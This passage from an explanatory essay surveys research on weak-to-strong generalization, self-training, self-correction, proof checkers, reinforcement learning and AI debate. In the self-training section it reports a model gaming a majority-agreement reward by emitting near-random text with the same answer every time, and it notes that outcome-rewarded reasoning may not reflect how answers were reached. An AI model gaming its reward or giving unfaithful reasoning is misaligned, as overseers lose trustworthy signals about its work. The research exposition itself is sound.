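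One of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents found, with a PGR of 0.93, works partly by selection. It searches the student's internal representations for a direction that separates better responses from worse ones, using only the fact that swapping two responses should reverse the verdict. The search doesn't show which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels, which takes one bit of information from them. The weak labels contribute more than this bit overall, because the method also uses them to weight examples and to run a first round of training.

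### When the supervisor's errors are easy to learn

The student could also learn the concept "what this supervisor would say", which fits the labels perfectly. If the student instead learns the truth and treats the supervisor's errors as random, each label takes about 0.88 bits to encode when 30% are wrong. An exact model of the supervisor reduces this to zero. If that model takes $K$ more bits to describe than the truth does, it gives the shorter total description after about $K/0.88$ labels.

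For $K = 20$, this happens after only 23 labels. After 10,000 labels, the truth is still the better description only if modelling the supervisor takes at least 8,800 extra bits. Neural networks don't minimise description length exactly, but the calculation shows why more labels can make a student worse. Burns and colleagues likewise expect that with unlimited data, plain training would make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

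They made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05. In another experiment, the supervisor used some of the student's internal features, so the student could easily reproduce the supervisor's errors, and it improved very little. When they replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

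In the main experiments, students copied some errors but not all of them, and larger students copied fewer. That is encouraging, though it may reflect how hard it is for one language model to predict the particular mistakes of a much smaller one. Human mistakes could be much easier to predict for a model that has read an enormous amount of human writing. (A student that copies a person's errors may also misreport what it knows, which a later section takes up.)

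Copying also developed during training. In reward modelling with a large gap between student and supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. But finding that moment required correct labels, which a real supervisor of a stronger model wouldn't have.

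### What pretraining had already included

Burns and colleagues raise a further objection to their own results, which they call pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining data included text by people who were good at the tasks. Simple science questions like those in one test had very probably appeared there in some form, and so had chess games by players rated 1,800 or more. A student may therefore have recovered knowledge that people had already written down, whereas the hope is to elicit knowledge that nobody has.

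They partly addressed this with images. AlexNet, an older image classifier, labelled photographs for students built on DINO, a family of vision models. DINO models had learned from images without labels, so the students couldn't have been recalling category names from that training. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The larger student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, for a PGR of about 42%.

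Leakage doesn't contradict the selection account, in which the knowledge has to come from pretraining. It weakens the prediction about future models, because knowledge that a model inferred may be less salient than knowledge that appeared thousands of times in its training data. The image experiment shows that weak labels can elicit structure learned without labels, but it doesn't test knowledge that people can't check, since they can see whether a photograph shows a dog.

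### Errors that conflict with what the student knows

The selection calculation assumed independent errors, but a model that always gives the same answer to the same question makes systematic ones. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can correct such errors by comparing neighbouring examples. The supervisor they used was a crude rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and otherwise gave no label.

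The rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" as positive, but correctly labels "a horrible waste of time" as negative. A student that sees the two as near-paraphrases can't easily keep the error without getting the other review wrong too. In the simplest case, where the student always gives paraphrases the same label, the theorem is

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with supervisor} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac32 c\right).$$

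Here $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate and $c$ measures how widely the correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones. If $\alpha = 10\%$, $c = 0.8$ and the student disagrees with the supervisor on 8% of examples, the student's error is at most 6%. The proof requires the supervisor to be right more than half the time within each class. A more general version holds even if the student treats only most paraphrases alike.

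On real reviews, the rule was wrong on 11% of the negative reviews it labelled, and the worst of five students was wrong on 4%. For positive reviews, the figures were 33% and 35%, so there was no correction. The theory predicted this difference, because $c$ was about 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. The students also learned to classify reviews that the rule couldn't label, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

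Whether a student can correct mistakes in its labels depends partly on how it represents the examples. A student that only counted words could have reproduced the rule exactly and learned nothing else. The student also needs similar examples that are labelled correctly, and it won't have them if the rater misunderstands a whole class of reactions.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider errors that the student can't represent. Their student predicts numbers and chooses the function, among those it can represent, with the smallest average squared distance from the supervisor's. If the student can also represent the truth exactly, then

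$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement between them},$$

with all three measured as average squared distances.

Suppose the supervisor's error has a component of size 3 in a direction that the student can represent and a component of size 4 at right angles to everything the student can represent. These components are the legs of a right triangle, so the supervisor's squared error is $9 + 16 = 25$. The student copies the first component but can't fit the second, so its squared error is 9 and its squared disagreement with the supervisor is 16. The theorem extends this to any convex set of functions, meaning a set that contains every blend of any two of its members. The functions a student can represent form a convex set when only a linear final layer is trained.

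The student's gain over its supervisor is guaranteed to be at least as large as their disagreement, and it can be larger. But a student that can represent all of its supervisor's errors may end up agreeing with it completely, which leaves no guaranteed gain. Disagreement can also be a bad sign, because a student that can't represent the truth may disagree with its supervisor where the supervisor is right.

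Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. Their guarantee requires a training objective that measures the mismatch between student and supervisor in the opposite direction from normal training. It also uses a blend of many classifiers, such as 100. The guarantee applies to log loss, so it doesn't ensure that the student gets more answers right.

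### Choosing and combining supervisors

If a student filters out some errors and copies others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the most useful. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest errors.

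They also show that unlabelled data can't always determine which supervisor to use. In another example, two truths are compatible with everything the student can observe. Training on one supervisor's labels increases the student's squared error by 1 if the first truth holds and reduces it by 3 if the second does, so some correct labels are necessary. The number needed to choose how to weight the supervisors depends on how much uncertainty remains about their relative value, not on the size of the student's representation. As in the selection calculation, a small amount of reliable information can be enough to decide how to use a much larger amount of weak information.

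Averaging is the oldest reason to combine supervisors. Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it could play better than the players it had learned from, which they called transcendence. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, note that temperature was important in that work. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses, and at a low temperature the model nearly always picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability.

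Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the others divide evenly among six worse moves. A model that reproduces these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, but at a low temperature it plays that move almost every time. This is a majority vote, so if 45% of players make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, the low-temperature model makes that mistake almost every time.

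The 2025 follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguishes averaging from two other possibilities. A student might learn which supervisor to follow on each kind of question, or it might combine their skills to do something none of them could do alone. Burns and colleagues' students usually had one supervisor, so averaging over supervisors can't explain their gains.

### How much training is too much?

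Several researchers have studied simplified networks in which they can calculate the effects of training time and the number of labels. In a random-feature model, the first layer is random and fixed, and only the final layer learns. Medvedev and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student of this kind can surpass its supervisor if training stops early (described in Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). Stopping early helps because the student learns the strongest patterns first, and much of the supervisor's error lies in weaker patterns that take longer to learn.

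In this model, the student's error can fall at best to roughly the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the student's is at best on the order of 0.01. Filtering can also remove part of the truth. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) proves that, in some of the cases it analyses, weak-to-strong generalization occurs only if the part of the truth in certain higher-order patterns is negligible compared with the supervisor's error.

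Wu and Sahai ask how many labels a student needs when its supervisor is barely better than chance. In their model, the student's representation emphasises the true distinction more than the supervisor's does. Its accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the ratio of true signal to noise in what the student has learned. A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. As the problem grows, there is a sharp threshold in the number of weak labels. Below it the student guesses, and above it the student becomes almost perfectly accurate.

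Counting bits makes this less mysterious. If errors are independent, a label that is right 51% of the time carries only about 0.0003 bits, but about 69,000 such labels could carry 20 bits. Wu and Sahai's supervisor makes systematic errors, so the information in its labels doesn't add up this simply. Their proof also assumes idealised, normally distributed features and a true labelling rule that lines up with a direction the student already emphasises. They expect a third phase, in which the student imitates the supervisor, once labels far outnumber features.

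These models keep the student's features fixed, but fine-tuning can change them. Burns and colleagues found that linear probes trained on correct labels were right 72% of the time on the original student's representations and 78% of the time after the student had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had made the true distinction easier to extract, even where the student's own answers didn't fully reflect it.

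*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of this kind of feature elicitation. The student is a two-layer network, and each task depends on one direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. Pretraining has narrowed the search for that direction to a subspace of $s$ dimensions. The student then finds the direction with $s^{3/2}$ weak labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regardless of $d$. If $d$ is a million and $s$ is a thousand, that is about 32,000 labels, while a learner without this prior knowledge would need on the order of a million.

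The student also keeps its other skills if it devotes enough of its network to them. However, the proof assumes that the supervisor has already learned the target task quite accurately, and it can't guarantee that the student finds the direction more precisely than the supervisor did. The proof therefore better explains how a narrow supervisor can activate one skill in a broader student than how a student surpasses its supervisor at that skill.

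These theories all give the student some advantage, such as better features, more features or stopping training early. Zeinalpour and Najafi remove all of these advantages. Their supervisor and student are linear models with the same features and training rule, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student can still do better than the supervisor, using only the supervisor's labels on new inputs.

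A student can outperform its supervisor without violating the data processing inequality because it can have less information and use it better. Suppose the supervisor estimates two quantities whose true values are 10 and 0.1, and each estimate is off by 1. Its total squared error is 2. A student that copies the first estimate and sets the second to zero has a total squared error of only $1 + 0.01 = 1.01$, because the second quantity is much smaller than the error in the supervisor's estimate of it.

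In Zeinalpour and Najafi's model, the number of labels determines how much the student discards. Too few labels make it lose the signal, and too many can make it copy the supervisor's noise. The useful range depends on the noise and on how quickly the features decline in importance, and it sometimes splits into two. When the student has more features than its supervisor, either the number of labels or the number of features can determine how much it discards, whichever is scarcer. The upper limit also appears in real language models. In a large 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, which Zeinalpour and Najafi cite, adding more labels from the supervisor eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger.

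## Self-critique, self-training and outside checks

In self-training, a model learns from whichever of its own answers it rates highest. Without outside help, this can work only if the model is in some respect better at judging answers than at writing them.

### Recognising a good answer

Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly 40% of the time. It then rereads its answers and accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so the accepted answers are right 64% of the time. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this improvement, here 24 percentage points, the generation-verification gap. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers it accepts and $u$ the share of wrong ones, then

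$$\text{gap} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,u} - a.$$

The gap is positive whenever $t$ is greater than $u$, but its size also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If the model gets a question right only 1% of the time, the answers that the same judge accepts are still right less than 3% of the time, because nearly all the answers are wrong and the judge accepts some of them.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on two sets of mathematics problems, using pretrained-only models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each answer once. The smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. For larger models that reasoned before giving a score, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining computation. In the example, that share is 24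 of the 60 missing points, or 40%.

When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger when the judge was better and smaller when the model writing the answers was better. Most models gained nothing on tasks that required looking up facts or reasoning beyond their ability.

### Sharpening

A model doesn't always give the solution to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose it starts a solution with "So" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "So", it divides its probability evenly among ten continuations, so each complete solution has a probability of 6%. After "Let", it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most likely word at every step starts with "So" and produces one of the 6% solutions.

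Best-of-N selection avoids this trap. The model samples $N$ solutions and keeps the one with the highest score, which here is the probability of the whole solution. With $N=10$, the chance of missing the 36% solution is $0.64^{10}$, or about 1%. Fine-tuning the model on solutions chosen this way teaches it to start with "Let".

This is an example of sharpening, Huang and colleagues' term for any training that moves a model towards the responses it already scores highest. They prove that once the top response has a probability above 50%, picking the most likely word at every step always finds it. One attempt is then as good as ten, although the model has gained no new information about the problem.

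Selection can't choose an answer that never turns up. A response with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ attempts to appear, on average, and Huang and colleagues average this number over all questions to get the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives its top-rated response $y^*(x)$ to question $x$. If that probability is 1/10 for half the questions and 1/1,000 for the other half, the coefficient is 505. To succeed on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of questions, best-of-N training needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon$ attempts per question.

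They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a total number of attempts that grows at least in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can sometimes do better, but only under further assumptions about the models.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-50 selection with seven models on six tasks, and it often beat picking the most likely word at every step. One small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, tended to assign higher probabilities to its correct solutions to competition problems than to its incorrect ones. Fine-tuning some of the models on their own selected answers also improved their performance.

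Sharpening therefore works only if the model already gives good answers some probability and rates them above bad ones. If the 36% solution contains a common misconception, the same procedure makes the model repeat the misconception nearly every time. Training can also save the computation that best-of-N uses on many independent attempts, by replacing them with one. But Huang and colleagues cite results showing that it can't save the computation in long chains of reasoning, where each step depends on the one before.

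### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three kinds of generation-verification gap. Computational gaps occur where checking a solution is easy but finding one seems hard, as with factoring. Aesthetic gaps occur where a model prefers writing that is better than what it can produce. Factual gaps resemble the difference between recognizing a name on a list and recalling it.

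A little knowledge helps a model much more in checking a suggested answer than in producing one. Suppose training has given a model 3 of the 10 bits needed to identify one drug name among 1,024. It can then reject seven out of eight wrong names, but if it has to name the drug itself, it is right only once in 128 attempts.

To see how factual gaps arise, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They fine-tuned two sizes of model from each of four families on these sentences. They then tested whether each model could supply the fact, confirm it, and reject a false version.

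In every model, verification developed before generation, and models could reliably confirm facts when they could produce hardly any of them. The gap usually closed with more training, but Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, still had one at the end. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed while verification declined more slowly and levelled off.

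They also replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models soon stopped producing the old answers but still confirmed them along with the new ones. No training sentence indicated that the old answers were now wrong. Such a model is an unreliable judge of anything that has changed, and real-world updates seldom include an explicit statement of what they replace.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern when Davidson and colleagues asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little written coverage, the models could neither state nor confirm the figures. With more coverage they could confirm figures that they couldn't state, and with the most coverage they could do both. Self-training could plausibly help with figures that a model can confirm but not state, provided its own attempts include the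 right one.

### Asking a model to check its own work

In self-correction, a model rereads and revises its answer, with no change to its parameters. Early reports of success were partly misleading. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way unless the procedure used the correct answers, for example to decide which answers to revise.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models without any such help. One task was satisfiability, or SAT, in which the model has to make a list of logical conditions true all at once. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only takes going through the list. The other tasks included reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The results for Claude Haiku 4.5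 show how much the task matters:

| Task | Right at first | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8% | 9.9% | 6.8% | 31.9% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |

On SAT, revision fixed most of the model's errors and made no correct answers wrong. On HLE, the final score rose slightly, but the model changed more than three quarters of the answers it had got right, which looks more like guessing again than correcting errors. Across all five models, revision turned at most 2.1% of SAT answers from right to wrong. Within BBEH, gains were larger on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify (correlation 0.65), though the verifiability ratings came from two language models.

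Self-correction improved the models' pooled results on every benchmark. The study didn't compare it with other uses of the same amount of computation, such as taking a majority vote over several fresh answers, so some of the improvement may come simply from trying twice.

Self-correction is riskier for stronger models because they have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. A model that is right 90% of the time gains 3 points by fixing 30% of its errors, but loses 3.6 points if it spoils 4% of its correct answers. Repeating the process doesn't remove the risk. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated self-correction settles into a stable state as the model's uncertainty falls, but a model can also become more certain of a wrong answer.

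### A weaker critic

A critique can also come from a weaker model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that criticising is easier than labelling, since a critic that can't solve a problem may still detect that a solution ignores one of the problem's conditions. They had a strong model write an answer, a weak model comment on it, and the strong model revise it.

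| Test | Strong model and weak critic | Strong model alone | After the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters; Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | The same pair | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | Qwen3, 8 billion; Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The AIME critic solved only 40% of the problems itself. However, the improvement on AIME was two problems out of 60, and the improvement on GPQA was also small.

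The critic may account for less of the large improvement on IFEval than it seems to. Jin and colleagues also paired the strong model's answers with especially bad critiques, preferring ones that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. The strong model still improved from 61.6% to 68.3% after revising. Because the experiment didn't test the strong model revising without a critique, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the advice and how much from a second attempt. Good critiques did help more than bad ones, and the best choices raised the score to 73.8%.

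The researchers then trained the strong model to answer as if it had already received a critique. Its average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, its average score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training.

This training used an outside check as well as the weak critic's opinion. The student learned from a critique only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. Checking the revised answers required knowing the correct ones, so the method would need some other filter for questions that nobody can grade.

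### What happens when the loop repeats

Song and colleagues found that when models repeatedly judged and retrained themselves, the generation-verification gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, and no more slowly in larger models. The answers also became less diverse, which matters because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time has nothing to choose between.

The score can also stop reflecting whether answers are correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and received a reward for every solution that reached the most common final answer. At first, it improved about as fast as a model trained on the true answers, and at its peak it had roughly doubled its accuracy on new problems.

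On the hardest training set, accuracy started falling after about 400 to 600 steps, while a model trained on true answers kept improving. The reward for agreement rose sharply just as accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the reward, since a model giving the same answer every time always agrees with itself. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, but choosing when to stop requires some problems with known answers.

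In September 2026, *When Updating Stops Being Learning* followed a similar loop for 15 rounds. It used R-Zero, a method in which one part of the system writes questions and another learns to solve them, with the majority answer again treated as correct. The question writer gets the highest reward for questions on which about half the solver's answers agree. At several points, the researchers tested the solver on the same 500 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each.

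| Round | Average accuracy of one attempt | Solved at least once in eight | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked in round 4, after which single attempts got worse and answers became less varied. Successful sharpening would have improved single attempts even as variety shrank, so the solver was losing correct solutions along with the variety.

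The paper also measures how much new material each round contains. It fits a small language model to the questions and answers of the previous round, then compares how well that model predicts the old data and the new. If the small model fitted the old data perfectly, the difference would be

$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_t \,\|\, D_{t-1}) + H(D_t) - H(D_{t-1}),$$

where $D_t$ is the distribution of data in round $t$. The first term is the mismatch between the two rounds, and the rest is the change in entropy. This "learnable information gain" reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, and then hovered around zero.

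The measure's name overstates what it captures. Random characters would also be hard for the small model to predict, so a round full of them would score highly without teaching the solver anything. And if the data become less varied, the fall in entropy can cancel out real novelty. Still, the measure worked well as a warning sign. In six self-training methods, it fell below a preset threshold between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping soon after the warning gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. This was within a point of the best result possible if the true answers had been used to decide when to stop.

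Adding selected outside data after stopping the paper's improved method raised the average mathematics score by another 2.1 points. This fits the closed-loop bound, under which a model can gain information about the world only from an outside signal, but the bound doesn't explain why the decline happened when it did.

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions for continued improvement in a system where one model invents tasks, solves them and checks the solutions. First, inventing and checking must stay easier than solving, as they are for factoring problems, but must also improve as the solver does, which they call asymmetric co-evolution. Second, the model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or more time to reason, so that it can absorb more complicated structure. Third, the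 system must seek out new information, such as documents that bear on its current mistakes, because a loop with no outside material soon runs out of useful new tasks.

The first two conditions concern computation, and only the last can add information about the world. A system needs such information more for predicting chemical yields than for doing mathematics.

Liu and colleagues tested parts of this account on small programming tasks by estimating epiplexity, the amount of structure that a limited observer can learn. Inferring a program from examples of its inputs and outputs offered much more to learn than running a program or working out its input. When they ran a standard self-play system, the estimates fluctuated instead of rising steadily, which supports their diagnosis of existing systems. They didn't test a system that meets all three conditions, so it remains a conjecture that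 meeting them would be enough.

### What an outside check adds

The term "self-improvement" can be confusing because many systems described that way use outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), defines it as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision, and explicitly allows separate verifiers and teacher models. Zenil and colleagues also point out that a system can run without people and still learn from instruments, experiments and proof checkers. They care about whether anything outside the model can show that the model is wrong. They add that models have made proposals so easy to generate that deciding which ones to accept has become the bottleneck.

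The simplest outside check returns only pass or fail. Each result carries at most one bit of information, reached when half of all attempts pass, and only about 0.01 bits when one attempt in 1,000 passes. Eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems can therefore supply at most 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. As with weak labels, such a small signal can have a large effect because it selects among outputs the model can already produce.

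An outside check can also certify answers that the person running it could never have produced. For example, a model could prove a new topology theorem about four-dimensional spheres and write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Lean's checker takes the definitions and axioms as given and confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It does this without any understanding of spheres. The proof contains all the mathematical ideas, and the checker adds only a verdict, which is valuable because it is so reliable.

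Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's proposed proofs is correct. Fewer than 2% of the proofs a human judge accepts will be correct, even if the judge accepts 95% of correct proofs and only 5% of flawed ones. With a proof checker that never accepts a flawed proof, that share rises to 100%, although its verdicts are the same length as the judge's. The checker stays reliable even if the model submits millions of attempts, whereas a fallible judge would accept a growing number of convincing mistakes.

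A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. If the definition of a sphere were wrong, the checker would certify a theorem about something else. Checking the definitions requires some knowledge of topology, but usually far less than finding the proof does.

Most checks are much weaker than this. Tests of a program try only some of its possible inputs. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the reward usually depends only on the final number, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines the written reasoning of models trained this way, partly by asking another model to work out the answer from the reasoning. It concludes that rewarding the outcome doesn't ensure that the reasoning is checkable or important to the answer. A supervisor who can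 check a final number therefore shouldn't assume that the steps leading to it reliably explain it.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with such checks has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

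Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve them all. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen to 54%, while its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 60%.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of pattern in real models. Trained models did better with few attempts, but base models caught up or overtook them with many. The base models could already have produced the solutions that the trained models wrote. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, expanded the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded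 that the base model sets the limit for current methods of this kind.

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, sharpening it directly should work as well. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a sampling method that favours responses with high overall probability. On a set of easier problems, the method improved three base models by 2 to 4 points, still 8 to 12 points short of what reinforcement learning achieved. On 120 difficult competition problems, it gave Qwen3-4B-Base no consistent improvement, while reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. But the sampler also produced many more responses that repeated themselves or never reached an answer, so the failure may be partly due to this sampler rather than to sharpening in general.

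They then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving about nine tenths of the full improvement. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Using the base model's top-ranked token at the points of disagreement gave 14.7%, so the trained model's particular choices mattered.

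This result gives some support to both views. The base model wrote 96% of the text, which suggests that most of the ability was already there. But responses were about 6,200 tokens long, so the other 4% is still roughly 250 choices. None of these was the base model's most probable token, so it gave each a probability of at most one half. The chance that it would make all 250 choices by itself is at most $2^{-250}$, or less than one in $10^{75}$. Many of the choices may not matter, and other sequences may work just as well. Even so, saying that a solution is within the base model's range can mean very little, because the model may have almost no chance of producing it.

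The combined system also kept much of the base model's variety. In 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Each attempt took more computation, however, because both models had to run.

Other researchers question what pass@256 measures. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed others that the base model had solved. The overall score can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve new problems. This is good evidence against the claim that training never enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. However, the base model may already have been able to produce the new solutions, since a solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per attempt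 has a 77% chance of not appearing in 256 attempts.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features associated with reasoning whose scores were near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The paper describes them as behaviour that training built from scratch. They could also be patterns that the base model was able to produce but almost never used.

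The two positions are closest when a problem has many steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 60% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice only the trained model can solve the whole problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in this way, by making the model more reliable at small tasks it can already solve until it can chain them together.

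Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and arrangements of operations they hadn't practised, but some lopsided arrangements remained difficult. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised scores on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

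By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem required both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped a model carry out longer chains of calculations only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. Without them, it gave no improvement, even though the model had mastered the individual parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which knowing the parts was enough.

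One reason for the disagreement is that the models differed in how well they could do the tasks before training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the question as unresolved but suggests that training mostly sharpens what a model already does well, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. This is consistent with a proof by Foster and colleagues, cited in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives the desired answers enough probability. This is the same coverage condition as before, applied to training with an outside check instead of the model's own score.

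A curriculum can, however, extend the range of problems a model can learn to solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the usual methods learn nothing from problems the model never solves, because there are no correct attempts to reinforce. A curriculum starts with problems the model sometimes solves. In the ten-step example, practice on shorter problems could make each step reliable enough for the model to sometimes solve the full problem, and training could then continue on that problem with the pass-or-fail check.

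## What a limited judge can decide through debate

A proof checker can certify a theorem, but most questions people ask models have no such checker. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate between two models instead. The models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know much less than either model, decides which one gave the more true and useful information. Developers would train a model by having copies of it debate each other and rewarding the winner. After training, the model could answer without a debate.

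"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge who asks two models where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first model points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The models follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and the judge relies on each model to raise the best objection it can find.

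A fully specified question, like a sum or a chess position, already determines its answer, so a debate can't add Shannon information about the answer. The debate can still add usable information, meaning that it helps a judge with limited computation predict the answer better. How much it adds depends on the debate's rules and on what the debaters can compute.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

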